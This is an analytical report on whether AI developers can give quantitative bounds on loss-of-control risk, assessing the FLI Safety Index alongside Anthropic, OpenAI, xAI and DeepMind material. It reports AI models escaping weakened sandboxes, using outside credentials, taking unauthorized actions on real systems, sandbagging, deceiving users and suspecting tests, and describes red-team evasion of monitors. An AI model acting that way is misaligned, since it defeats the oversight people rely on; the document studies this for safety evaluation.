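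Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists eight ways a model could cause harm. For example, a model could plant backdoors in code, poison the training data of future models, copy itself out of the company, or sabotage decisions inside a major government. It might also deliberately do safety research badly, a little at a time, which Anthropic calls diffuse sandbagging.

The argument for the August rating is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which has the structure of a risk model with words in place of the numbers. Anthropic claims, among other things, that:

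- its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide;
- severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely";
- if a model did have such misalignment, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

These words could describe very different levels of risk, as some invented numbers illustrate. If "very unlikely" means 5 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is 0.05 × (1 − 0.6), or 2 percent, which many people would hesitate to call low. If the words mean 1 percent and 70 percent, the chance is 0.3 percent. These results are 2 million and 300,000 times Russell's figure of one in a hundred million. The true figure could be much smaller if the model is too weak to do the harm, so the estimate depends heavily on the claim about hidden abilities.

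Anthropic reaches "very unlikely" by combining four weaker arguments. It considers unnoticed misalignment of this kind "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and also "unlikely" based on its assessment of the present ones. Its experiments with deliberately harmful training and its review of the training it actually used each lead it to "somewhat unlikely." Together, the four arguments can support a stronger conclusion than any one of them if they fail for different reasons. However, a model that recognizes tests would undermine at least the assessment of the present models and probably the experience with earlier ones too. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its analysis, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

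It also claims that its list of threats is sufficient, and a bound would need strong evidence for that.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) could have used the reports from October, February and April, which came out before it stopped collecting evidence on June 3, but its entry on Anthropic's strategy mentions none of them. A reviewer might have given Anthropic credit for the reports as a strategy, but a risk level of "very low" would not have counted as an entry in the column for quantitative bounds.

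### A test rate of 3.1 percent

When it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also published a figure that looks more precise. It tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of the scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the release.

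This is a large improvement in a habit that developers should worry about, but it doesn't put an upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe. A test rate could do that only if every catastrophe had to start with the tested behavior and real situations were no more dangerous than the test. A model can also sabotage research using only the files it is supposed to have, or persuade an employee to act for it, and neither would count toward the 3.1 percent.

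The rate could also be far too high as an estimate of the risk of catastrophe. A model that uses a password it happens to find to finish its task has broken a rule, but this usually causes no terrible harm. Anthropic also weakened the sandbox on purpose, and a deployed model might rarely find such an easy way to escape.

The 3.1 percent figure covers only the narrow failure of crossing the sandbox's boundary, and it is a rate per scenario, not per year. At that rate, Mythos 5.2 would have a 96 percent chance of crossing the boundary at least once in 100 independent situations like those in the test. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict.

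Anthropic evidently doesn't convert the test rate into its overall rating. Mythos 5 left the sandbox more than 12 times as often as Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic rates both models "low."

Meta has promised to publish a description of how its models should behave, including accepting shutdown and not seeking power by coercion, and then to report how well they comply. These compliance rates will cover behavior much closer to loss of control than most safety benchmarks do, but they will have the same limits as the existing rates when used as bounds.

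### Incidents outside the sandbox

Real incidents avoid the objection that a test is artificial. The difficulty is deciding what to divide them by.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on an evaluation in which it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's generally released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent). With so few runs, the true rate for this setup could easily be between 10 and 36 percent.

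Anthropic searched its own records and found four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured test had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed, in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

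Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million per transcript, which can't be compared directly with Russell's one in a hundred million because his figure is a risk per year. At the per-transcript rate, a company with 481 million transcripts should expect about four incidents. In most of the transcripts, the model also had no opportunity to attack anybody. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged only 9.2 million for closer review, and four in 9.2 million is one in 2.3 million.

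A company could therefore publish a rate of one in 47,000 or one in 120 million from nearly the same incidents. The incidents involved more than one model. Claude itself did the closer review of the flagged transcripts, so a fault that Claude models share could have hidden some cases. The search is still valuable because it shows that failures at least this severe happen. That sets a lower limit on the risk, while FLI asks for an upper limit in its column.

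### What METR checked

The most detailed outside checks on Anthropic's ratings come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. It reviewed the pilot report in 2025 and has reviewed several later ones.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the August rating, with reservations. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They were also not confident that the methods behind the report would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was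 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic has released stronger models since July. If one became capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion would depend entirely on the evidence about safeguards and alignment that METR found inadequate. The rating could then rise sharply even if the model's aims had not changed.

The October review was also fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers highly capable models and the company has redacted it significantly.

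METR had much better access for its work on a different danger, that AI speeds up AI research beyond anyone's ability to manage the results. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

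The better access created another problem for readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, since faster competitors would add to the danger. But METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the public cannot examine them. A bound that only one outside organization can check would be better than an unchecked one, but an FLI reviewer would have to take it on trust.

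In March, METR (2026) raised the concern that models' awareness of being tested weakened Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the February report did not adequately support a rating of "very low." These objections make METR's agreement with a rating of "low" in the autumn more credible.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of "rogue deployment," in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The failure it assesses is more specific than Anthropic's, and the assessment period is exact, from February 16 to March 16. But the report covers only one month and four of the Index's nine companies, and the next generation of agents will have different abilities.

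### xAI's numerical limits

The numbers in xAI's August 2025 Risk Management Framework show why FLI could credit the company with a quantitative threshold for loss of control but find no quantitative safety plan.

For loss of control, xAI requires a model to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on a benchmark called MASK before deployment. MASK uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then puts the model under pressure to say something else and counts how often it lies. For misuse, xAI requires the model to answer fewer than 5% of restricted queries, such as requests for help with dangerous weapons.

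To turn the MASK limit into a bound, xAI would need to know how likely people are to lose control of a model that lies in, say, 49 percent of these tests. Nobody has a way to convert a rate of lying into that probability. A model that never lied on MASK could still disable its monitor during a long task if it treated the monitor as an obstacle and nobody asked about it.

The limit on lying under pressure is also very loose, since a model that lies 49 percent of the time would pass. Few employers would accept that rate from a person with access to their servers. The limit for restricted queries looks stricter, but it gives less protection when users can reword a query and try again. If each new wording had an independent one-in-20 chance of success, a user who tried 20 of them would have a 64 percent chance of getting an answer.

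### What OpenAI quantifies

OpenAI gives numbers for the size of a disaster and for the speed of self-improvement that would count as Critical, but its Preparedness Framework sets no upper limit on the probability of either. FLI also found no written requirement for OpenAI to notify an outside body if its tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk.

OpenAI's system cards contain many measured rates. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, OpenAI reported deception in 2.1 percent of the model's reasoning responses, down from 4.8 percent for the earlier model o3. It measured this on a large set of conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. In a typical case of deception, a model claims to have finished work it did not do.

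The figure is a better basis than a sandbox test for a bound on this modest failure, because the sample resembles real use. OpenAI could add a confidence level, allow for cases that its monitor misses, and state a limit on how often ChatGPT deceives users in this way. Such a limit would be useful to customers, but it would be little help in assessing the risk from a model that behaves well in millions of ordinary conversations and waits for a rare chance to do something worse.

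### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Google DeepMind's 2025 agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, contains no risk figure of this sort, but the safety cases it proposes could include one. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, an inability case is the argument that a model is too weak to do the harm, and a control case is the argument that safeguards would catch misaligned behavior.

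METR's reason for accepting Anthropic's "low" is essentially an inability case. A control case stays valid for longer as models improve and is easier to quantify. Suppose Google DeepMind asks a team of experts to play a hostile model and smuggle harmful changes past its monitors. If they succeed in 2 of 200 attempts, the 95 percent upper limit on the monitors' failure rate is about 3 percent. The company can assume the model is hostile instead of estimating how likely that is. If it shuts the model down the first time it catches an attempt, the chance that a hostile model ever succeeds also stays near 3 percent, however many attempts the model would otherwise have made.

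That would be a quantitative bound on a control failure, though not an impressive one. It would hold only while the experts were at least as good at evading the monitors as the model is, and only if the company actually shut the model down. Google DeepMind would have to publish the results for a particular system, along with the assumptions, before FLI could enter them. The agenda only explains how a company might build the argument, so FLI was right not to treat it as a finished one.

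### Leaders' personal estimates

Some company leaders have given much larger numbers than anything in their safety documents:

- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on *The Logan Bartlett Show* in October 2023 that the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of" human civilization might be "somewhere between 10 and 25 percent." At an Axios event in September 2025, he gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly."
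- Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said at the Abundance Summit in March 2024 that there was some chance AI would end humanity, "about 10% or 20% or something like that."
- Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, declined to give a number on Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025, because it would imply a precision that does not exist. He called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible."

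Employees below top management have also given risk estimates. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports a leading researcher's estimate from 2026, given after a colleague resigned over similar concerns.

These estimates are about different events. Musk and the Anthropic researcher were talking about the end of humanity, while Amodei's 2023 range covers a wider set of catastrophes, including people misusing AI and countries fighting over it. None of the speakers gave a time period in these quotations, though a 20 percent risk by 2030 is much more alarming than the same risk over the next century.

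The estimates also cover the whole industry's future, while Anthropic's "low" rating applies to particular models at a particular time, so Amodei's 25 percent does not contradict it. A person can believe that today's models are too weak to cause a catastrophe and that later ones, perhaps from another company, may well cause one.

These figures fail as limits on risk because they are only best guesses. "More than 10 percent" is also a lower limit, when a limit on risk has to be an upper one. Hassabis's refusal to name a number is more careful, but it leaves a regulator with no figure to compare against an acceptable risk.

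The guesses affect what FLI can reasonably ask for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of disaster at one in four, so he can hardly call it alarmist to ask for evidence that the risk is lower. But nobody can derive that evidence from his guess, and lowering the guess to 5 percent would not make Anthropic's models safer.

### Would any of them fill the column?

None of these items would meet the request in the column for quantitative bounds on the risk that control or alignment fails. Anthropic's risk report is closest in substance because it covers that kind of failure and presents an argument that outsiders can challenge. A control case with measured results would be closest in form. The table compares the items.

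| Item | Failure | Period | Outside check | Why it does not meet the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's "low," August 2026 | Models' actions that contribute to catastrophe | Models as of July 2026 | METR agreed, with strong reservations | A word does not set an upper limit |
| Mythos 5.2's 3.1 percent | Using credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox | One test scenario | News coverage only | Catastrophe could happen without this behavior |
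| Four incidents in 481 million transcripts | Unauthorized access to real systems | Past transcripts | Anthropic informed METR | It is a count of known cases, so the true number may be higher |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Rogue deployment inside four companies | Four weeks in early 2026 | METR did the assessment | It is an outsider's snapshot and not a company's plan |
| xAI's limits | Lying on MASK; answering restricted queries | None | None required by the limits | They restrict test scores, not the risk of losing control |
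| OpenAI's deception rate for GPT-5 | Deceptive answers to users | The sampled conversations | None in the rate itself | The failure is too minor and too common |
| Google DeepMind's safety cases | Harm that the model cannot do or the safeguards would catch | Set separately for each deployment | Depends on the case | It is a method without a result |
| Leaders' estimates | Anything from a very bad outcome to extinction | None stated | Impossible to check | A best guess does not rule out a higher risk |

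## Whether anyone could pass, and whether the criterion tells companies apart

None of the figures that companies publish belongs in the column for quantitative bounds, so all nine companies have the same entry. One objection is that the column can't be used to distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Another is that perhaps no company could earn a better entry. Both objections concern what testing specialists call construct validity, which The Markup (2024) explains as how well a test measures what its designers wanted to evaluate.

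The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wants the existential safety domain to measure how prepared companies are for extreme risks. That could mean how responsibly they behave, given what is currently possible, or whether their preparations are good enough. If nobody knows how to produce a quantitative safety bound, the lack of one is poor evidence that a company is behaving irresponsibly, though it may still be good evidence that its preparations are inadequate.

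### One entry for nine companies

A test has a floor effect if it is so hard that nearly everyone who takes it scores at the bottom. If a teacher gave ten-year-olds a calculus exam, most would get zero, and the results wouldn't show which of them were good at arithmetic.

The bounds column is an extreme case. Suppose a reviewer gives each company up to 40 points for everything else in the domain and up to 10 for a quantitative bound. One company gets 12 points for everything else and another gets 7. Both get 0 for the bound, so they stay five points apart, but their scores fall from 30 and 17.5 percent to 24 and 14 percent. Counting the bound makes both companies look worse without adding information about how they differ.

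The column also fits badly with the Future of Life Institute's own rule for choosing evidence. In 2024 FLI wrote that it selected indicators that highlight "meaningful differences" in safety practices and left out precautions for which it had no conclusive evidence of a difference. The Summer 2026 report has a similar passage. The column is only part of the strategy indicator, and the rest does differ between companies. But FLI has kept an identical entry for every company through three editions, and it evidently considers the entry important. It complained in the Winter 2025 report that companies' rhetoric "has not yet translated into quantitative safety plans," a passage quoted in Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025).

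The domain's letter grades have a milder floor effect. The table shows how many of the 36 pairs among the nine companies got different letters in Summer 2026.

| Domain or column | Pairs with different results, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | 34 |
| Current harms | 32 |
| Information sharing | 31 |
| Governance and accountability | 30 |
| Risk assessment | 27 |
| Existential safety | 20 |
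| *Column for quantitative bounds* | 0 |

The six Fs account for 15 of the 16 ties in existential safety, partly because averages are rounded to letters and an F covers every average below 0.7. The averages that FLI published for its first two editions separate the companies much better than the letters do. In 2024 the averages differed for all 15 pairs of companies, and the letters for 12. In Summer 2025 the averages differed for 20 of 21 pairs, and the letters for only 11. Some of these differences are too small to mean much, since a single reviewer could account for Meta's lead of 0.1 over xAI in Summer 2025. FLI could still reduce the floor effect considerably by publishing the averages again.

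FLI can reply that it gives its reviewers a scale based on absolute standards, so that a company doesn't get a good grade merely for being better than its rivals. If an inspector tests nine wells and finds too much arsenic in all of them, the result doesn't help anyone choose between the wells, but the people who drink the water need to know it. Tegmark, FLI's chair, wants regulation to apply absolute standards too. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) quotes his call for "an FDA for AI," modeled on the US agency that approves drugs. Companies would have to convince this agency that their models are safe before selling them.

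This is a good defense of an absolute standard, but not of an entry that is the same for every company. An inspector would normally report how much arsenic each well contains, whereas the column's "none found" doesn't show how far a company is from an adequate plan. The column also does little for another of Tegmark's aims. According to press coverage quoted in a forum thread, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, he hoped executives would react to the Index as universities do to the U.S. News rankings, and try to do better next time because people pay attention to the results. The first company to publish a bound would stand out, but until one does, the column puts no company ahead of another.

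An absolute standard can be very hard to meet and still separate companies if it gives partial credit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company did badly, but scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. In 2023, a group of 15 academics and AI specialists compared six companies' policies with 42 practices recommended by the UK government. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence reports that no company met more than 82 percent of them and that several fell well short.

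*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) surveys earlier scorecards of AI companies and finds that scores almost always vary considerably between companies. FLI's column probably shows no variation because FLI gives no credit there for anything less than a published plan with a bound.

### Whether the standard is attainable

No company could meet Russell's standard for a general AI agent with any method known today, but the standard in FLI's column is less strict. A company could already use a control case to produce a weaker bound, such as a 3 percent limit on the chance that a hostile model gets past the company's monitors. FLI found no plan with even this kind of bound, so the limits of the science don't fully excuse the companies.

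But the companies have little to gain from publishing a limit. A 3 percent limit would look alarming in a headline, and publishing it wouldn't necessarily earn a better grade on FLI's scale.

Another objection is that nobody can bound the risk from something that nobody has defined. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, says AGI is too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically" (Fortune, 2025). A developer can avoid this problem by naming a particular system and a particular failure, such as a coding agent that works for an hour without leaving a record. That bound would be meaningful, but it would not cover the future systems that the domain is mainly about, so Khlaaf's point remains a difficulty for anyone who wants to bound the risk from AGI as such.

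To estimate what is attainable now, Stelling and colleagues took the best score any company had achieved on each criterion and calculated that a company with all of these practices would score 54 percent, three times the median. They call this figure the peer ceiling. This suggests that better policies are practical, because at least one company has already adopted each practice. The ceiling is lowest, at 39 percent, for the analysis and evaluation of risk, which includes setting a risk tolerance, where every company scored below 25 percent.

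No company scores above zero in FLI's column, so none can improve its entry by copying a rival. In the domain as a whole, a company that combined its rivals' best work could probably earn more than the D+ that the best companies received. A company with Anthropic's risk reports, OpenAI's monitor for coding agents and Google DeepMind's research agenda would have better evidence than any of the three, and the grading scale requires only a basic strategy for a C.

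Defenders of the column can concede that nobody could pass and still want to keep it, because if no one can show that a system is safe, that is a reason not to build it. News Sniffer's *AI firms 'unprepared' for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns*, a copy of a July 2025 Guardian story, quotes Tegmark comparing the situation to a gigantic nuclear power plant in New York City due to open next week without a plan to prevent a meltdown. The owner couldn't defend the opening by saying that nobody knows how to write such a plan. Likewise, it could be fair to blame an AI company for going ahead, even though it would be unfair to blame it for failing to do the impossible.

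A critic of the column therefore has to assume that FLI should grade companies only on what they can control, and that building advanced AI without a quantitative safety bound can be reasonable. A company might argue that testing and monitoring are enough for now, or that a less careful rival would otherwise build advanced AI first.

A defender of the criterion has to assume that the danger is great enough to put the burden of proof on the developer. Amodei and Musk have made that easier to argue by publicly putting the risk of disaster at 10 percent or more. The defender also has to assume that a company could hold back and that this would make the world safer. Anthropic disputes the second of these assumptions for cases where careless rivals carry on.

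The weakest assumption is that only a number can show a system is safe enough. Drug regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its risks and accept fairly weak upper limits on how often rare side effects occur. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a certain reaction, the 95 percent upper limit on its frequency is still about one in 1,000. Tegmark's proposed agency would ask companies to convince experts, and a company might do that with a good argument but no overall bound.

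The FDA also differs from a test that nobody can pass, because companies regularly get drugs approved. An agency that could never approve anything would in effect be enforcing a ban. Banning AGI until someone can prove it safe may be the right policy, and a person who believes so can consistently give a low grade to every company trying to build it. But that grade would reflect the decision to build AGI, and it would mislead a reader who took it as a measure of how hard the company had worked on safety.

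### Plans that outsiders cannot see

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) looks only for public plans, so a company with a secret safety bound gets the same entry as a company with none. FLI acknowledges in its Summer 2026 report that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor strategy because companies control what they disclose. Other scorecards of AI companies have the same weakness.

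FLI's 2024 survey asked companies for the highest probability of a global catastrophe that they would accept without pausing development. Only xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) filled in the survey, and both left this question blank. They may have had no figure, preferred not to share it, or skipped the question because it was number 84 of 85. Zhipu AI answered several other questions with "Not convenient to disclose," including one about whether it had set a danger threshold for releasing a model's weights, which hints at a threshold but doesn't confirm one.

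It is fair for FLI to withhold credit for unpublished work. A secret bound gives the public no assurance, because outsiders can't examine its assumptions or find out whether the company has quietly relaxed it. A company with a good reason for secrecy can let an outside organization read the evidence and publish a judgment, as Anthropic has done with METR. However, "none found" does not mean that a company has never estimated the risk.

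Relying on documents can also make a company look better than it is. FLI can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It also concedes that it may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture. A company with an impressive but dishonest plan could therefore get a better grade than one with a sound but unpublished plan.

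### Numbers without meaning

A criterion that rewards numbers may encourage companies to make them up or to publish numbers that mean very little. For example, when FLI's 2024 survey asked companies to describe any quantitative risk thresholds, Zhipu AI gave a "leakage rate of 0.02%" for content security, except in a "bottom line" category where it would tolerate no leaks. It didn't explain what counted as a leak or how it measured the rate, so outsiders can't do much with the figure, even though it looks precise.

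Even a poorly explained number can be shown to be wrong in a way that a risk rating of "very low" cannot. Suppose Zhipu AI had defined a leak, and an auditor found five leaks in 5,000 randomly chosen answers. If the true rate were 0.02 percent, the auditor should have found about one, and the chance of finding five or more would be 0.4 percent.

FLI could also guard against unsupported numbers by requiring a method and a list of assumptions with each bound, neither of which the column's heading mentions. Davies (2025), in *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*, quotes Russell's complaint that companies admit to high risks and "can neither justify nor improve those numbers." A reviewer who shares his views would probably not be impressed by a bound without an argument behind it.

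The Index's own ranking is too precise. It places Z.ai above Alibaba Cloud because of a 0.01-point difference in scores that combine very different kinds of evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which compares ten AI models on seven indicators, is more cautious. It gives its ranking little emphasis because its combined safety score, like FLI's overall score, mixes model behavior with developer disclosure, and it states that 13 of the 70 underlying scores are estimates. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) sensibly warns its readers, many of whom buy AI products, that the Index's scores don't certify how safely a model will perform in use.

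### One gap in two domains

The Future of Life Institute also asks for numbers in the safety frameworks domain. In Winter 2025 it listed "measurable thresholds" among the basic requirements that companies failed to meet, and in Summer 2026 it again found that thresholds were rarely quantitative. A company that is bad at measuring risk might therefore lose marks twice for the same fault.

A threshold and a bound are formally different, but the requests for them are closely related. FLI bases its indicators for safety frameworks on the work of SaferAI, the nonprofit that produced the study by Stelling and colleagues. In SaferAI's scheme, a company should also state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. A company that states neither this tolerance nor a bound on its actual risk has made two separate omissions.

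The objection is more convincing when a company lacks a justified threshold and a calculated bound for the same reason. If it doesn't know how test scores relate to real harm, it can't produce either one, and a reviewer who takes off marks for each is penalizing the same lack of knowledge twice.

If reviewers deducted 0.3 points for the missing numbers in each of the two domains, a company's overall score would fall by only 0.1, or 0.05 per domain. Because FLI rounds down, that can still change the grade. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, and reversing just one of the two deductions would raise it to 2.33, a C+. Nobody outside FLI can tell whether reviewers made such deductions.

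### What the companies have said

Companies have said little against the grades. For the first edition, OpenAI declined to provide any information, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta emailed links to documents they had already published. None of the four disputed the method in its response.

In July 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told the Guardian that the latest safety assessments did not take into account "all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts." That is very likely true, since FLI relies mostly on public evidence. The objection would be stronger if the company had named something relevant that FLI had missed.

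After the Winter 2025 edition, OpenAI told Euronews that it invests heavily in safety research and tests its models rigorously, and Google DeepMind pointed to its safety framework. Neither company addressed the finding that it had no adequate plan for controlling superintelligence. *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (Kachwala, 2025) reports that xAI sent what appeared to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies," and that Anthropic, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud didn't respond to Reuters.

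Mistral has made the most substantial objection. After it came last in Summer 2026, it told AFP that the Index's framework doesn't suit its way of developing models (*Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*). It told Axios that businesses that download its models can build in the safety controls they need. It also argued that having a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models are the check on that risk.

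Mistral's argument is relevant to the strategy indicator, under which FLI asks how a company would prevent an extreme concentration of power. FLI's reviewers accepted a similar point in 2024, when they noted that Meta's open releases might reduce some of that risk, but Meta still got an F. Mistral's argument is weaker on loss of control, because once anyone can download a model, the developer can't withdraw it or make sure that anybody monitors it. A bound would then have to cover every way people might modify and use the model, which is much harder than covering one company's servers. Mistral could have made its case to the reviewers, but Tegmark told AFP that FLI had contacted the company "many, many times" about the survey and got no response.

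In none of these statements did a company object to the bounds column or claim to have a bound that FLI had overlooked.

Independent criticism of the method is scarce too. Stelling and colleagues observe that most assessments of safety frameworks, among which they include the Index, choose their criteria without an explicit link to established risk management in other dangerous industries. This applies less to the bounds column than to most of the Index, since aviation regulators set numerical limits on the probability of failure. SaferAI also isn't an independent critic, because it supplies FLI with both evidence and indicators. Much of the detailed criticism comes from FLI's own section on limitations.

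Tegmark told Axios that the Index is already affecting discussions inside the companies. He pointed out that more than half of them now answer the survey, which he took as a sign that they care. Participation has risen from two of six companies in 2024 to five of nine in Summer 2026, but the entries in the bounds column have not changed.

### A ladder toward a bound

FLI could keep demanding a bound and also give credit for progress toward one. The scale below illustrates one way to do this, but FLI doesn't use it. To reach a step, a company must have completed the earlier steps too.

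| Step | What is public about the risk that control or alignment fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | No estimate from the company |
| 1 | The company's estimate, in words or numbers, with the method behind it |
| 2 | An outside reviewer's judgment of that estimate |
| 3 | An upper limit on the probability of a defined failure, with its assumptions |

An estimate counts only if it is of a serious failure, so OpenAI's rate of deceptive answers in ChatGPT doesn't qualify, and neither does xAI's limit on how often a model may lie in a test.

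Anthropic reaches step 2, because it has published risk ratings with detailed arguments and METR has reviewed several of them. It would already have reached that step when FLI stopped collecting evidence in June. The other eight companies are at step 0. This ladder separates only 8 of the 36 pairs of companies, compared with 0 for the column and 20 for the letter grades.

A finer scale tells companies apart better. For example, it could give a company half a step for helping an outsider assess a risk such as AI agents running inside the company without permission, even if the company hasn't published its own estimate. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would get that half step because they all took part in METR's pilot assessment of this risk.

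| Company | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | Published risk ratings that METR has reviewed |
| OpenAI | ½ | Took part in METR's pilot; its own published rates cover lesser failures |
| Google DeepMind | ½ | Took part through Google; has a method for safety cases but no published result |
| Meta | ½ | Took part; has promised reports on the risk from internal use |
| xAI | 0 | Limits on test scores only |
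| Z.ai | 0 | Says it has an unpublished strategy |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | No estimate found |
| DeepSeek | 0 | No estimate found |
| Mistral | 0 | No estimate found |

This version separates 23 pairs, slightly more than the letter grades do. It separates Meta from the other companies that got an F, but the last five are still tied. Part of the floor effect therefore comes from the companies rather than the test, because no scale based on public evidence can separate companies that have published nothing relevant.

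The lower steps are also clearly attainable. Any company could reach step 1 by writing a report like Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind could do so by carrying out one of the safety cases it has described and publishing the result.

A company could reach step 1 of the ladder with a careless estimate, and step 2 even if the reviewer rejected the estimate, so the lower steps reward openness more than safety. Readers might also assume that a company at step 2 of 3 is two thirds of the way to a safe system, although the last step could well be harder than the others combined. FLI could prevent this by printing the step next to the present entry, so readers would see that Anthropic has gone further than its rivals but still has no bound.

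## Whether the judges settled the answer in advance

A finer scale would change the grades only if reviewers were willing to give credit for less than a guarantee. One reviewer has said publicly that today's approach to AI may never be safe enough. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which picks the reviewers and writes the grading sheets, also campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The wording of the test, the choice of reviewers or the selection of evidence could therefore have fixed the verdict in advance.

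### Russell's doubts and the 2024 scale

In 2024, Russell doubted that the current approach to AI could provide quantitative guarantees of safety, and he expected the problem to get harder as the systems grow (Hardin, *AI Safety Index Released*, 2024). He added that the approach is "really a dead end" if it can never support the necessary guarantees.

Russell said only that the whole approach might be a dead end. But in 2024 even a C required a strategy that would probably work, and a reviewer who suspected a dead end could hardly say that a company following the approach had one. The highest grade such a reviewer could consistently give was a D. The scale FLI has used since Winter 2025 makes a higher grade easier to justify, because a C now describes what a plan contains.

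The test also resembles a research program that some people behind the Index had just proposed. Russell, Yoshua Bengio (another 2024 reviewer) and Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI with others. FLI reported that an unnamed reviewer that year also stressed the need to move toward "logical or quantitative guarantees of safety." FLI added its entry for a quantitative safety plan seven months after it published Russell's comment.

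The timing suggests that these views shaped the criterion, though FLI could also have taken the idea from nuclear or aviation regulators. Either way, a company that thinks guarantees are the wrong goal is unlikely to get an A.

### Who chose the panel

Tegmark personally invited the 2024 panel. FLI preferred academics and nonprofit leaders to limit conflicts of interest, and it chose which panelists would grade existential safety. It has not named those graders but calls them "technical reviewers," which fits Bengio, Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj better than the other three panelists, who were a philosopher, a governance researcher and the founder of an advocacy group. Four was also the minimum number of reviewers per domain that year, so these four may have been the graders, but that is only a guess.

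If the guess is right, half of the group had signed the paper on guaranteed safe AI. The four also had close professional ties. Bengio founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Krueger and Maharaj are core members, and Krueger was also a member of the Berkeley center that Russell directs. Colleagues can disagree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who have never worked together.

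The published scores limit how much one reviewer who had decided in advance could have lowered a company's grade. Anthropic averaged 1.57, a D+, for existential safety in 2024. If one of four reviewers had failed it on principle, the other three would have averaged about 2.1, a C, so the company would have done poorly even without that reviewer. If two had failed it on principle, the other two would have averaged about 3.1, a B, and the published grade would have been very misleading.

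Nothing in the published comments suggests that the judges settled the answer in advance. Reviewers praised Anthropic's awareness of technical problems such as deception before judging its approach unlikely to prevent the main risks. Bengio left after the first edition, and Anthropic's score then fell to 1.00, although the scale had also become harsher. Of the paper's authors, only Russell was on the Summer 2026 panel.

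### FLI's campaign against superintelligence

FLI had taken a public position on AI development well before it graded any company. In March 2023 it circulated an open letter calling for a six-month halt to AI training, but the industry ignored it (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”*, 2025).

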